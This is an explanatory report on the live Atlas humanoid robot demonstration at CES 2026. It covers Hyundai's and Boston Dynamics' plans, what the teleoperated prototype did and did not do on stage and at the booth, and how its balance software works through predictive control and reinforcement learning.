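# The live Atlas demonstration at CES 2026 and what it showed

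## What is Atlas, and why was it on a stage in Las Vegas?

Atlas is a series of humanoid robots from the American company Boston Dynamics, which has used the name for three different designs since 2013. On 5 January 2026, an electric Atlas research prototype got up from the floor of a stage in Las Vegas and walked around for several minutes while an engineer steered it from nearby. The demonstration was part of a press event held by Hyundai Motor Group, the South Korean carmaker that controlled Boston Dynamics and planned to use the robots in its car plants.

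### Boston Dynamics and its owners

Marc Raibert founded Boston Dynamics in 1992 as a spin-off from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he had run a laboratory for legged machines. For years the company worked only as a defence contractor. It released its first commercial robot, the dog-like Spot, in 2019, followed by Stretch, which unloads boxes in warehouses. Its business consists of these two robots. Crowe (2026), in *Boston Dynamics, Google reunite on next-gen Atlas humanoid*, put the company's 2025 revenue from them at around $130 million, with more than 500 robots deployed that year.

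Boston Dynamics has been sold three times. Google bought it in December 2013 and agreed in 2017 to sell it to SoftBank, a Japanese technology group. Hyundai agreed to buy 80 per cent from SoftBank for about $880 million in December 2020, and the deal closed in June 2021, which is why accounts differ on the year. SoftBank kept the rest, with a right to sell it to Hyundai if Boston Dynamics did not list its shares in the United States. New investment by Hyundai reduced SoftBank's stake to 9.65 per cent, and SoftBank used its right to sell in July 2026, according to *Hyundai Motor Group to take full ownership of Boston Dynamics* (Nam, 2026). *Hyundai Motor takes full ownership of Boston Dynamics* (Byun, 2026) reported that Hyundai owned the whole company by November. Hyundai was still only the majority shareholder at the time of the Las Vegas event.

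Hyundai was also the first customer for Atlas, and its parts subsidiary, Hyundai Mobis, was to supply the actuators (the motor units that drive the joints). An order from Hyundai is therefore weaker evidence of demand than an order from an unrelated carmaker. The group also has a financial interest in the robot's reputation. Securities firms that Nam cited in July 2026 valued Boston Dynamics at up to 100 trillion won, roughly a hundred times what Hyundai paid for its 80 per cent stake.

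### Three robots with one name

The hydraulic Atlas, whose joints ran on pressurised fluid, appeared in July 2013. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, paid for most of it and wanted a machine for search and rescue. The first version drew its power through a cable and had 28 degrees of freedom. Each degree of freedom is an independent way to move, usually provided by one powered joint. An elbow that only bends has one, while a shoulder that swings forward, lifts sideways and twists has three. Several university and industry teams programmed Atlas robots for the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest that included driving a vehicle, opening a door and closing a valve, and a team using Atlas finished second in the 2015 final. Later hydraulic models were smaller, ran on batteries and became famous through videos of jumps and backflips. Boston Dynamics retired the line on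 16 April 2024.

A day later, Boston Dynamics introduced the electric Atlas prototype, the robot that would later move on stage in Las Vegas. The company's *An Electric New Era for Atlas* described it as "designed for real-world applications", but it remained a research platform. In January 2026, Hyundai called the prototype a research model for testing the capabilities that later products would need.

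The product Atlas is the version for sale, and Boston Dynamics unveiled it at the Las Vegas event. It is blue and has a four-fingered hand. Zachary Jackowski, the company's general manager for Atlas, said that it had far fewer unique parts than the prototype and that its components suited the car industry's supply chains. Those changes are meant to help manufacturing, and an audience would not notice them in a walk across a stage. This version did not walk at the event. WBUR's *Hyundai and Boston Dynamics unveil humanoid robot Atlas at CES* (2026), a news report from the room, described it as a static model, which the prototype introduced with a sweep of its arms at the end of its turn.

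Both robots on the stage were called Atlas, so it was easy to credit one with the qualities of the other, and the publicity did little to prevent this. Two weeks earlier, Hyundai Motor Group (2025) had promised that "the new Atlas robot" would leave the laboratory and make its first appearance on a stage, and had called it a step towards commercialization, without mentioning that there would be two. Jackowski's welcome, "for the first time ever in public", was true of the electric Atlas, but its hydraulic predecessor had competed in front of spectators more than ten years before.

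### The event of 5 January 2026

CES, formerly the Consumer Electronics Show, is a trade fair held in Las Vegas every January. Large exhibitors hold press presentations just before the halls open, when reporters from around the world are already in town. In 2026 the exhibition ran from 6 to 9 January. Hyundai scheduled its media day for 5 January, from 1:00 to 1:45 p.m., at the Mandalay Bay Convention Center, with a live stream on YouTube.

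Hyundai used those 45 minutes to present what it called its AI Robotics Strategy, and the walking robot was one item in the programme. A group of Spot robots opened the show by dancing to a K-pop song. Executives from Hyundai, Boston Dynamics and Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, presented the plans. Raibert, who now heads a separate research institute that Hyundai funds, came to watch, which Crowe took as a sign of how much the announcement mattered to the companies.

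What they announced was mostly about the future, and all of it comes from the companies themselves.

Boston Dynamics (2026) said in its press release that it would start building the product version of Atlas immediately at its Boston headquarters, and that it had already committed every robot it would deploy in 2026. Fleets would go to a Hyundai training centre and to Google DeepMind, and other customers would have to wait until early 2027. These commitments are weak evidence of commercial demand, because Hyundai is the company's majority owner, Google DeepMind is a research partner, and neither recipient was going to put the robots on a production line that year.

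Google DeepMind is to supply Atlas with foundation models, which are large AI models that developers train on very broad data and then adapt to many particular tasks. DeepMind's models for robots are called Gemini Robotics. The aim is a robot that can do varied work without an engineer programming each routine. Carolina Parada, DeepMind's head of robotics, told the audience that a robot can learn almost anything that people can consistently demonstrate to it by remote control, though tasks that need sensors it lacks are still limited. Parada also said she was excited "to begin working" with the Boston Dynamics team, so the partnership was a plan for later robots and the walk on stage did not test it.

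Hyundai said it would open a Robot Metaplant Application Center (RMAC) in the United States in 2026. Robots there are to practise movements such as lifting, turning and recovering from a stumble. Hyundai wants to retrain the robots repeatedly on combined data from this practice and from its working factories.

As part of a $26 billion investment in the United States over four years from 2025, Hyundai Motor Group plans a plant that can build 30,000 robots a year, with production on that scale planned for 2028. Crowe reported the figure as 30,000 humanoids, but Hyundai and Boston Dynamics both wrote "robots". Boston Dynamics also makes Spot and Stretch, so the number of Atlas robots in that total is unknown. In a separate product announcement, Boston Dynamics said only "thousands of robots per year".

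Hyundai plans to have Atlas do parts sequencing, which means picking car parts and placing them in the order the assembly line needs them, at its electric vehicle plant near Savannah, Georgia, from 2028. It expects the robot to assemble components by 2030 and to take on heavier and more complicated jobs later. Each process must first be proven on safety and quality. Hyundai repeated the two dates in July 2026. The Korea Daily's *Atlas Humanoid Robot* (2026) reported that by October the companies were training Atlas at a plant in Georgia.

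### The published specifications

Boston Dynamics published figures for the product version of Atlas, and most news reports of the event repeated some of them. The fullest list is in its sales sheet *Embodied Manufacturing Intelligence* (2026), dated 23 December 2025.

| Property | Published figure for the product Atlas |
|---|---|
| Height and weight | 1.9 m, 90 kg |
| Degrees of freedom | 56 |
| Reach | 2.3 m |
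| Lifting capacity | 50 kg for an instant, 30 kg sustained, 20 kg with one hand |
| Battery life | 4 hours, or 2 hours with heavy lifting |
| Battery change | 3 minutes, by the robot itself |
| Charging time | 1.5 hours |
| Operating temperature | −20 to 40 °C |
| Ways of operating | autonomous, teleoperated with a virtual reality headset, tablet control |

Both companies' press releases gave only the 50 kg figure, which is the most Atlas can lift for a moment. The more useful number for a factory is 30 kg, which Boston Dynamics says the robot can lift repeatedly.

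The company advertises that Atlas can work around the clock because it changes its own batteries. When one runs low, the robot is supposed to walk to a charging station, swap it for a fresh one and go back to work. The battery figures, at least, are consistent with this. A battery charges in an hour and a half and lasts two hours even under heavy lifting, so a spare would be ready before the robot needed it.

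Boston Dynamics says that customers can adapt the robot to their own use in less than a day, and that once one Atlas has learned a task, the skill can be shared with the whole fleet. The company also says the robot can work around people without a safety fence, because it detects anyone who comes within a certain radius and pauses until they have passed.

These figures, including the "56 degrees of freedom" and "50 kg" that appeared in news reports, come from the seller, and the robot's first fleets had not yet shipped. They describe the product Atlas, which stood still throughout the event, not the prototype that walked on stage. The prototype did not lift weights or change a battery on stage.

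### Who or what is in control

The last line of the table is the most relevant to the demonstration. Autonomy means that the robot chooses its own actions from what it senses, with no person steering. Teleoperation means that a person controls the robot from a distance. This can range from indicating a direction to walk in to guiding each movement of the arms, for instance by wearing a headset and moving their own hands for the robot to copy. Boston Dynamics uses the word only for headset control and lists steering by tablet separately, but both are teleoperation in the ordinary sense because a person decides what the robot does next.

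An operator could not steer dozens of joints one by one while keeping a two-legged machine upright, so even a teleoperated humanoid relies on a whole-body controller. This onboard software turns a command such as "walk forward" into coordinated motion of all the joints and keeps the robot balanced. For example, when a robot raises an arm to wave, its weight shifts, and the controller must adjust the legs and trunk to keep it from falling. In November 2026, Boston Dynamics released a video of Atlas, with wheels in place of feet, making a full turn in the air and landing. The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot pulls off 360-degree spinning jump on wheels* (2026) described the jump as a test of the robot's motors and whole-body control.

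Jackowski acknowledged that a person was steering Atlas in Las Vegas, and added that in real use the robot would move around on its own. Asking whether it was remote-controlled or acted by itself is too coarse, because the contributions of the person and the software have to be worked out separately for each movement.

The event raises two questions. The first is what people in the room and on the live stream saw the prototype do, and which part of that the engineer controlled. The second is what a few minutes of this can show about the robot Hyundai plans to put in its factories, which is a different model and is meant to work without an operator on tasks that nobody attempted on stage.

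## What did Atlas do on stage, and what did it not do?

During its few minutes on stage, the Atlas prototype got up from the floor, walked around and showed how far its joints could turn. It did not pick up any objects or face any obstacles, and the product version of Atlas did not move. Starting the next day, Atlas handled car parts in public at an exhibition booth in another building.

### From the dance to the reveal

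According to Creative Collaboration's *CES 2026* (2026), a copy of a report by the news site Mashable, the event opened with a dance by Spot robots before the formal announcements. Boston Dynamics had been selling Spot for years.

Jackowski then introduced the humanoid. *CES 2026 Robotics Highlight* (2026), a blog post by the robot retailer RobotShop, quotes Jackowski telling the audience that it was time "to officially take Atlas out of the lab". Atlas was already lying on the stage floor when Jackowski welcomed it to the stage.

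Atlas began by standing up. Creative Collaboration called the movement awkward and passed on the company's explanation that a robot need not get up the way a person does. TechRadar's *CES 2026 robots were wild, silly, and sometimes disappointing* (2026), by a technology journalist who was at the fair, was more admiring. In its account, the robot lay flat in a position the journalist would have struggled to get out of, rose "effortlessly" by bending its joints in ways no human could, and casually stepped forward. The two descriptions are compatible, since a movement can look strange and still be easy for the robot.

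The prototype then walked fluidly around the stage for several minutes, sometimes waving to the crowd and swivelling its head like an owl, according to an Associated Press story carried by WBUR. *The Way Boston Dynamics’ New Robot Moves Is Skin-Crawlingly Unnatural* (Tangermann, 2026) adds that after walking confidently to the front of the stage, the robot spun its hands like a drill, rotated its head and turned its entire torso around. It can do this because its hip, wrist and neck joints turn through a full circle without reaching a stop. Atlas can therefore turn its upper body to face backwards without moving its feet, as a person would have to. That could save steps in a job such as moving parts from a shelf to a rack behind the robot. Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, told the audience that there was "more to it than just copying nature".

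According to Crowe, who edits the trade publication The Robot Report, Atlas stood, walked, waved, spun, bent, waved again and left the stage, in that order. The spin was probably the torso turn that Tangermann described, but Crowe could have meant a turn on the spot.

The Associated Press reported that the demonstration ended with the prototype swinging its arms theatrically to introduce the blue product version. The press release from Boston Dynamics (2026) likewise mentioned a live demonstration of the prototype and an unveiling of the product.

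The reporters did not time the individual movements. The only duration they gave was "several minutes", out of a programme that Hyundai had scheduled for 45 minutes.

### Where the accounts differ

The Associated Press reporter wrote that the demonstration "appeared flawless", while Crowe called it "low-key". These judgements concern different things. The version of the agency's story that WBUR carried is almost the same as an earlier one, but it adds the remark about flawlessness and a passage on why robot makers seldom show humanoids live. That passage gives the example of a Russian robot that fell on its face in November. In this context, "flawless" probably means that Atlas did not fall, stumble or get stuck.

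The reporter's "appeared" is also a sensible qualification. Spectators would have noticed a fall, but without a list of the planned movements they could not have noticed a wave that the robot left out or a step that the operator corrected in time.

Crowe's "low-key" describes how ambitious the routine was. A humanoid that walks, waves and bends no longer surprises someone who covers robots for a living. Both reporters can be right, and a modest routine is easier to perform cleanly because it has fewer movements that are likely to go wrong.

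The accounts of the ending are harder to reconcile. Crowe reported that Atlas left the stage and that the product version appeared "later" from behind a curtain. The Associated Press reported that the prototype introduced the product version. Creative Collaboration reported that Boston Dynamics announced the product while Atlas was walking around.

Crowe's article contains evidence against its own order of events. It includes a photograph, supplied by Hyundai, of the two robots on stage together, and according to the caption, the prototype helped unveil the new version. The use of a curtain is consistent with this, because the prototype could have gestured towards it as it opened. Most likely the prototype took part in the reveal, and either Crowe shortened the sequence or the robot left and came back.

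It is also unclear how much of the "several minutes" Atlas spent walking. One viewer of the event, commenting on the Associated Press story that WBUR also carried, complained on Slashdot, a technology forum, that the robot "just stands there while they roll videos". The comment is anonymous and sarcastic, so it deserves little weight against a reporter's account, but both could be accurate if Atlas walked for part of the time and stood still during the films. The phrase therefore can't be taken as a measurement of how long the robot can walk without a pause.

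Only TechRadar mentioned Atlas dancing and striking poses like those in a bodybuilding competition. TechRadar did not give the day, and Boston Dynamics showed Atlas at its booth all week, so the robot may have danced and posed there rather than on stage.

### The conditions and what was missing

The prototype walked on a stage in a hotel ballroom. A stage is an easy surface for a legged robot because it is firm and level and doesn't change during a routine. Boston Dynamics also knew in advance where the robot would walk and could keep the area clear.

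The company also knew at least the outline of the routine in advance. Atlas got up as Jackowski welcomed it and gestured towards a model that someone must have positioned beforehand, though the engineer who steered the robot from nearby may have chosen the exact moment of each wave. The audience could not ask for a different movement. None of the reporters described anyone crossing the robot's path, so the walk did not test the feature that is supposed to make the product version of Atlas pause when a person comes close.

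Most importantly, Atlas did not handle any objects. Its hands turned and waved but held nothing, which another Slashdot commenter, who admired the robot's balance, called disappointing. The work Hyundai has in mind for Atlas, beginning with parts sequencing, consists almost entirely of handling things. A robot can wave with its hand a few centimetres off target, but when it reaches for a part, an error of that size can make it miss the part or knock it over.

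The stage also had no stairs, doors or obstacles. The hydraulic Atlas had faced such tasks in public more than ten years earlier, and TechRadar's journalist, who was there, remembered robots struggling to climb over obstacles or open a door. The electric prototype may well be better at both, but the demonstration didn't test this because the robot only had to cross an empty floor.

The reports also mention no disturbances to Atlas's balance, such as a push, a slippery surface or an unexpected weight, which engineers use to test whether a robot can recover. On stage, Atlas had to handle only the weight shifts caused by its own movements. Those shifts follow from commands its software already has, unlike a shove from a passing worker.

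The product version of Atlas only stood on stage. The audience could judge its size, colour and general shape, but not whether it walked as well as the prototype or worked at all.

### What was live and what was on screen

The presenters described many abilities that Atlas did not demonstrate. If Creative Collaboration reported the order of events correctly, they listed the product version's strength, reach and water resistance while the prototype walked on stage, which made the two robots even easier to confuse.

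The company showed some things only on video, such as Atlas swapping its own battery. The Slashdot commenter who regretted the lack of object handling had enjoyed that video and wished the company had done the swap live. The commenter didn't say whether the video showed a working robot or an animation. A third commenter said the presentation illustrated factory work with computer-generated images instead of footage from a real plant. These comments are weak evidence of what the videos contained, but they fit the reporters' accounts, none of which mentions Atlas changing a battery or doing factory work on stage.

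Some claims were purely verbal. RobotShop quoted Jackowski as telling the audience that the planned factory would be able to produce 30,000 "Atlas robots" a year. In their written announcements, the companies used only the word "robots". If the quotation is exact, Jackowski promised more than the companies did in writing.

### Atlas at the exhibition booth

The exhibition opened on 6 January at the Las Vegas Convention Center. Lee (2026) reported in the Korean newspaper Aju that Hyundai's booth there covered 1,836 square metres. The Tech Lab, in the middle of the booth, resembled a research laboratory, and visitors could watch the Atlas prototype there doing the kind of work that was not shown on stage.

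Atlas did a parts-sequencing task with roof mouldings, the strips of trim that run along the roof of a car. The Investor (2026), a Korean business news site, described Atlas lifting them one by one and placing each in its own slot on a multi-level rack. Lee added that the robot used cameras and AI models to adjust its grip strength as it worked. Hyundai had already tried this task with the prototype at its plant in Georgia.

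At the booth, Atlas acted on its own, whereas on stage a person had chosen at least some of its actions. Boston Dynamics' engineers had collected new data on the task and spent several days training what The Investor called an "autonomous AI policy", the part of the software that selects the robot's next action from its current sensor readings. The policy had to locate a moulding and guide the hand to it. The Investor reported that this was the first time Atlas had performed a production task autonomously in public.

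Engineers stood beside the robot in teleoperation gear, ready to take over if it made a mistake. Aya Durbin, who leads Boston Dynamics' work on applications for humanoids, told The Investor that this was "not just a demo" but "a live experiment", and that the engineers' corrections went back into the system. Such corrections are useful because they come from situations in which the policy fails. For example, if the robot grips a moulding too close to one end and cannot fit it into the slot, an engineer can take over and regrip it. The developers can then add the correction to the training data as an example of the right movement from that starting point.

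The arrangement also shows that Boston Dynamics expected errors. The number of errors is unknown, and neither The Investor nor Lee reported how many mouldings Atlas placed, how long each one took or how often an engineer stepped in. A visitor who watched for two minutes could not have judged how often Atlas needed help. That rate matters because a robot that needs help once a day is close to being useful in a factory, while one that needs help with every tenth part still requires somebody to stand next to it.

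Hyundai's own descriptions were more generous. Hyundai Motor Group (2026), in an account of the booth, credited the prototype with "fully autonomous actions in work environments" and did not mention the engineers with their equipment. It also said that Atlas and Spot carried out "self-learning" in the Tech Lab, although The Investor reported that people collected the data, trained the policy and supplied the corrections. A second Hyundai page, Hyundai Motor Group (2026), put the prototype's strength at more than 32 kg. Strips of roof trim weigh far less, so the task tested the robot's precision but barely tested its strength.

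Visitors could also watch talks and live demonstrations at a separate Tech Stage. It held hourly sessions on Atlas, Spot and MobED, a small wheeled platform made by Hyundai (Hyundai Motor Group, 2026). Crowe noted that the Atlas demonstrations at the booth were partly autonomous and partly teleoperated, but did not specify which were which. The parts sequencing was autonomous, at least until an engineer intervened. The teleoperated performances may have been the ones on the Tech Stage. The dancing and posing in TechRadar's article would fit there, since the article described the factory work as part of "other demos".

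Visitors could not tell by looking at Atlas whether a policy or a person was choosing its actions, because it moves the same joints either way. The best clue is usually someone nearby with a tablet or headset, but even that can mislead, because the engineers in the Tech Lab wore teleoperation gear while the robot worked by itself.

Spot, not Atlas, was the robot that handled stairs and doors at the booth. Hyundai Motor Group's *CES 2026* (2026) described Spot going up and down stairs on an inspection round, and The Investor reported that it opened a door with its gripper after an engineer gave the command. Someone who heard that "a Boston Dynamics robot" had climbed stairs at CES could easily have assumed it was Atlas.

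The product Atlas was also on display at the booth, and again there is no report that it moved. Hyundai Motor Group said its hands had three fingers, while Crowe reported four. A row of the company's older machines stood nearby, including a two-legged robot from 1990 and a hydraulic Atlas from 2016.

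## Who was steering, and what did the robot do by itself?

An engineer near the stage steered Atlas, while software moved its joints and kept it from falling. WBUR published the statement that an engineer "remotely piloted" the robot, and Crowe described the demonstration as teleoperated. Neither reporter identified the program that ran that day, so the software's role is an inference, though a very safe one, based on the mechanics of walking and what Boston Dynamics has published about its control software.

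### Three levels of remote control

In the simplest kind of remote control, engineers prepare a movement beforehand and the operator chooses only when it starts. *Flipping the Script with Atlas* describes a library of such movements that Boston Dynamics built for the hydraulic Atlas. The company's engineers calculated each jump or vault ahead of time and gave the robot a rough map of the obstacle course, with the stunts to perform along the way.

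Even a stored routine needs constant correction because timing errors, such as a foot landing slightly early or a motor responding slightly late, add up. Boston Dynamics' *Picking Up Momentum* compares playing back an animation without correction to sprinting through a forest with closed eyes.

An operator using a joystick or tablet steers the robot continuously. On many legged robots, the joystick sets the walking speed and rate of turn, and software plans the body's path and the steps to follow it. The tablet control that Boston Dynamics offers for the product version of Atlas probably works similarly.

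A virtual reality headset gives the operator much finer control. Boston Dynamics described its headset system for the electric Atlas in an account of joint work with the Toyota Research Institute. The operator sees through the stereo cameras in the robot's head and holds a controller in each hand. If the operator moves a hand one centimetre, the robot's hand moves one centimetre. The first version had one extra tracker, on the operator's chest. The operator could make the robot crouch or reach up to a high shelf, but could not make it take a step. The developers then added a tracker to each of the operator's feet, so that Atlas would step when the operator stepped.

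At this third level, a person chooses where the hands and even the feet go, but the system still runs on top of Boston Dynamics' balance controller, which also keeps the arms from hitting the robot's body. The operator's sense of balance doesn't help the robot, because the operator feels only their own weight shifting. Atlas has a different mass, distributed differently, and may be holding something heavy while the operator's hands are almost empty.

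### Which level did the engineer use on stage?

Neither WBUR nor Crowe named the device the engineer was holding. Crowe mentioned both the headset and the tablet as options for the product version, but did not say whether either was used on stage. The word "teleoperated" can cover both, so it does not identify the device.

The movements themselves are better evidence. A person's head turns roughly 80 degrees to each side, so an operator whose movements the robot copied one-to-one could not have made Atlas's head turn as far as it did. Such an operator also could not have made its hands spin, turned its torso all the way round, or made it stand up the way it did. Atlas must have performed these as stored movements, or the engineer had a separate control for them, such as a slider for the angle of the neck. Walking and waving fit any of the three levels.

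The engineer therefore most likely steered the walk with a joystick or tablet and started the gestures one at a time. Atlas may instead have run through a longer stored sequence while the engineer only adjusted its path. Boston Dynamics would have to publish the operator's commands to settle this.

When Jackowski said Atlas will normally move around on its own, he was referring to these commands. In a factory, other software would have to use the robot's cameras and a description of the job to decide where the robot goes and when it stops or reaches for something. The engineer made those decisions on stage, so the audience didn't see how well Atlas makes them. But the balance software does the same job whether a person or a program gives the command to walk forward.

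### Why steering commands cannot keep a robot upright

The difficulty of balancing is easiest to see in a simplified model called the linear inverted pendulum. Rotella's *Humanoid Model Predictive Control* describes it as the starting point of most simplified methods for planning a humanoid's steps. The model puts the robot's entire weight at one point, the centre of mass, which stays at a constant height z above the floor. A weightless leg connects this point to the foot. The horizontal distance from the foot to the centre of mass is x.

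The leg can only push along its own length. To hold the centre of mass at a constant height, the upward part of the push must equal the robot's weight, which is its mass m times the acceleration of gravity g. If the leg leans, the push also has a sideways part, and this is x/z times as large as the upward part. The sideways force is therefore mgx/z. Dividing by the mass gives the acceleration:

x'' = (g/z)x

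Here x'' is the horizontal acceleration of the centre of mass. It points away from the foot and increases with distance from it, so a small error grows. In an ordinary hanging pendulum, gravity instead pulls the weight back to the middle.

For a centre of mass 1 metre high, an illustrative value for a robot of about Atlas's size, g/z is 9.81. Its square root, usually written ω, is about 3.13 per second and determines how fast the robot falls. If the robot starts at rest with its centre of mass slightly off, the offset after t seconds is the starting offset times cosh(ωt), a function that starts at 1 and soon grows exponentially. An offset of 1 centimetre becomes about 2.5 centimetres after half a second and 11.5 centimetres after one second. From then on it doubles roughly every 0.22 seconds.

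A walking robot stops such a fall by placing a foot a distance v/ω ahead of its centre of mass, where v is the speed of the centre of mass. The exponential part of the motion then disappears, and the robot would glide to a halt directly above its foot. At 1 metre per second, the distance is about 0.32 metres.

Small errors in this distance have large effects. If the foot lands 5 centimetres too close, the centre of mass passes over it at about half a metre per second, and the robot needs another step. If the foot lands 5 centimetres too far ahead, the centre of mass stops about 19 centimetres short of it and falls backwards. Ordinary walking makes use of the first case, with each step a little too short to stop the body's forward motion.

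A real robot can also correct its balance without taking a step. Its feet have length and width, so it can press harder on the toes or heel, and it can swing its arms and trunk. *Walking on Partial Footholds Including Line Contacts with the Humanoid Robot Atlas* (2016) describes tests of the limits of these corrections, in which the hydraulic Atlas walked on surfaces so narrow that its feet touched only a line or a point. The robot combined quick steps with upper-body movements to regain its balance.

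An engineer with a joystick can't supply any of this. The command "walk forward" doesn't specify where the next foot should land to within a few centimetres, how hard the toes should press or how far the knee should bend. Someone watching from the edge of the stage would not notice that the robot's centre of mass was a centimetre off. People need around a quarter of a second to react to something they see, and in that time a fall already under way more than doubles. A computer must therefore calculate the balance. In principle, that computer could sit beside the stage and send its results by radio, but Boston Dynamics says the calculation runs on the robot, so a lost signal would not make the robot fall.

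### What the software does at every moment

The most detailed public account of software for the electric Atlas is *ZEST* (Sleiman, Li and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Boston Dynamics and the RAI Institute, which Raibert heads. They trained controllers for an Atlas about 1.8 metres tall and weighing about 100 kilograms. *ZEST* does not connect this work with CES, so it is evidence of what the company's software can do, but only indirect evidence of what Atlas ran on stage.

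A controller first needs data on what the body is doing. On the hydraulic Atlas, Boston Dynamics used inertial sensors, which measure rotation and acceleration, along with joint-angle sensors and force sensors. Many robots feed such readings into a separate program, a state estimator, which calculates the body's position and speed. Sleiman and colleagues left out the state estimator and gave their controller the torso's rotation rate, the direction of gravity, the angles and speeds of the joints, and its own previous command. They suspect the previous command lets the controller detect whether a foot is on the ground. For example, if it has just commanded a knee to straighten and the knee has moved less than usual, the leg is probably carrying weight.

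This controller used no camera images or measurements of the robot's position in the room. An inertial sensor cannot directly measure which way the robot faces, and estimates of that direction drift over time. A robot with only this software could walk well but still wander towards the edge of a stage after a few minutes, so it would need someone to steer it. Atlas has cameras that could prevent this, but it does not need them to cross an empty, level floor, so the walk in Las Vegas is not evidence that it was using them.

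Next the software has to set where the foot should go and how the rest of the body should move with it. Some controllers calculate the foothold explicitly, much as in the pendulum example but with a fuller model of the robot. Others, including the one in *ZEST*, convert sensor readings directly into joint commands, which determine where the foot lands.

The commands are target angles. Sleiman and colleagues' controller issued a new set every 0.02 seconds, or 50 times a second. Their model of Atlas had 30 degrees of freedom, so this comes to 1,500 target angles a second. (The complete robot has more, because each of its grippers adds seven.)

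Each joint then has a simple control loop that acts like a spring with a damper. The motor pulls the joint back harder the further it is from its target, and the damping slows it more the faster it moves. For a joint with inertia I, the researchers set the stiffness to Iω² and the damping to 2Iω, where ω is now the joint's chosen speed of response. This makes the joint return to its target as fast as it can without swinging past it. A higher ω gives quicker movements, but the researchers found that too high a value makes the robot brittle in practice.

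A fiftieth of a second later, the sensors supply new readings and the controller corrects its commands. This loop has to be fast. In simulated tests of a trained controller, a delay between command and motor hurt performance more than pushes, slippery floors or changes in weight did. Performance stayed acceptable with delays of up to three control steps, or 0.06 seconds. A human reaction takes about four times as long. The engineer's steering commands could arrive half a second late without much harm, because a late turn only changes where the robot ends up.

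### Control by prediction

Boston Dynamics has used two main methods to produce these commands, and the older one is model predictive control. The controller uses a mathematical model of how each possible action would change the robot's position and motion. Starting from the latest measurements, it predicts the near future for many possible actions, chooses the best one and carries out only its beginning. Then it measures again and repeats the calculation.

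Prediction lets the robot act before an error appears. In Boston Dynamics' example, the controller can lean the robot back slightly before the hands lift a heavy object, because the model includes the object's weight. If Atlas used this method on stage, it could have compensated for a wave of its arm in the same way, by shifting its trunk as the arm began to rise.

The model has to be accurate but simple enough to calculate in time. For the early parkour and dance routines, the company's engineers used a very simple model that treated the robot as a single body with a centre of mass and a resistance to turning. Later they included every joint and the momentum of each part of the body. According to the company, Atlas usually falls over when a prediction is wrong.

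Several aims can compete for the same joints, so the software has to find one movement that serves them all. Wu and Bertrand, in *Momentum-based control framework, capturability-based walking control*, did this on the hydraulic Atlas by writing each aim as an equation, such as keeping the centre of mass between the feet or moving a hand closer to its target. An optimisation program then found the joint accelerations that came closest to satisfying all the equations, given that the feet can push against the floor but not pull on it. A last step converted the accelerations into motor torques. This is how a robot can wave while it walks without separate arm and leg programs interfering with each other.

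Predictive control works best when engineers can specify in advance which parts of the body will touch the ground, and when. The version that Sleiman and colleagues used for comparison allowed contact only through the hands and feet, so it could not normally handle a crawl or a forward roll, in which the knees, forearms or back take weight.

The electric prototype still used predictive control in 2025, underneath the headset system. If the engineer in Las Vegas wore a headset, predictive control probably kept the robot balanced. With a tablet, it could have been either method.

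### Learning to move in a simulator

Reinforcement learning is the newer method. It trains a policy, which is a neural network that issues joint commands. At first these commands are useless. A training program runs them on a simulated robot, scores the result with a numerical reward, and adjusts the network so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. In February 2025, Boston Dynamics announced a partnership with the RAI Institute to develop Atlas's abilities this way.

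Policies rewarded only for walking forward often learn to move in ways that score well but look jerky or unnatural. Sleiman and colleagues instead rewarded the policy for imitating a recorded movement. A person wearing motion sensors, or filmed by several cameras, walks across a studio, and software fits the recording to the robot's proportions. The policy then learns to reproduce the movement with Atlas's weight and motors. Popular Science's *Humanoid robots are breakdancing, with mixed results* quotes Boston Dynamics as saying that an earlier Atlas video also used references from human motion capture and animation.

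The reward in *ZEST* gives the policy points for matching the recording and for every moment it keeps going, and deducts points for rough or excessive movements.

| Part of the reward | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | match with the recording in seven respects: the body's position, orientation, speed and rate of turn, the joint angles, and the positions and orientations of key body parts | +1 each |
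| Survival | the attempt has not ended | +1 |
| Smoothness | change from one command to the next | −0.15 |
| Joint acceleration | sudden movements of the joints | −0.00001 |
| Joint limits | angles beyond the permitted range | −1 |
| Torque limits | more turning force than the motors may use | −0.1 |

Each imitation score has the form exp(−e²/4σ²), where e is the error and σ sets how much error is tolerable. For the body's position, σ is 0.4 metres, so a policy that is 10 centimetres off still earns 98 per cent of the points, while one that is 80 centimetres off earns 37 per cent. This tolerance helps with balance, because if a foot slips, the policy can depart from the recording to keep the robot upright and lose very few points. The program also ends an attempt when the robot strays too far from the recording or hits something too hard. The reward contains no separate rule for staying upright,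 but the policy learns to balance because a fall forfeits all later points.

The policy outputs corrections to the recorded joint angles. One unit of output moves a joint's target angle by 0.05 to 0.2 radians, or about 3 to 11 degrees, with larger values for joints that need more help, such as the hips and knees. When the researchers had the policy produce complete joint angles from scratch, it performed worse than every other variant they tried.

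Training each movement took about ten hours on one graphics processor, which ran 4,096 simulated robots side by side. With the published settings, this comes to about 9,500 hours of simulated movement, or more than a year of continuous practice. The RAI Institute's *Reinforcement Learning Accelerates Humanoid Behavior Production* (2025) reported about 150 million simulator runs for each of an earlier set of Atlas manoeuvres.

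A simulator never matches a real robot exactly, and a policy trained in one can come to depend on the simulator's errors. Sleiman and colleagues trained two sets of policies for the G1, a smaller humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree. The sets differed only in how the simulator represented the linkages at the waist and ankles. Both did well in simulation. On the real robot, the policies from the more accurate model worked, while those from the cruder model failed in all three movements the team tried.

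The remedy is to improve the models and also to vary the simulation on purpose, so that the policy cannot rely on any one version of it. *ZEST* changed the friction of the floor, altered the mass of each body part by up to 10 per cent and added noise to the sensor readings. It also pushed the simulated robot at random moments, changing its speed by half a metre per second. By the pendulum formula, such a push moves the foothold needed for balance by about 16 centimetres, so the policy had to learn to step further when pushed.

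The researchers then transferred the finished policies to the real Atlas without further training. During a walk of eight and a half seconds, its joints differed from the human recording by about 3 degrees on average, and its torso by about 2 degrees. Atlas rolled from heel to toe, almost straightened its knees and put its feet down quietly. These details come from the recording and are very hard to produce by rewarding each one separately. Reporters in Las Vegas saw a fluid walk, as one would expect from such a policy, but a different method could also have produced it. In a simulated comparison, predictive control followed the same kind of walking recording slightly more closely than the learned policy did, although the learned policy was clearly better at jogging and at a cartwheel.

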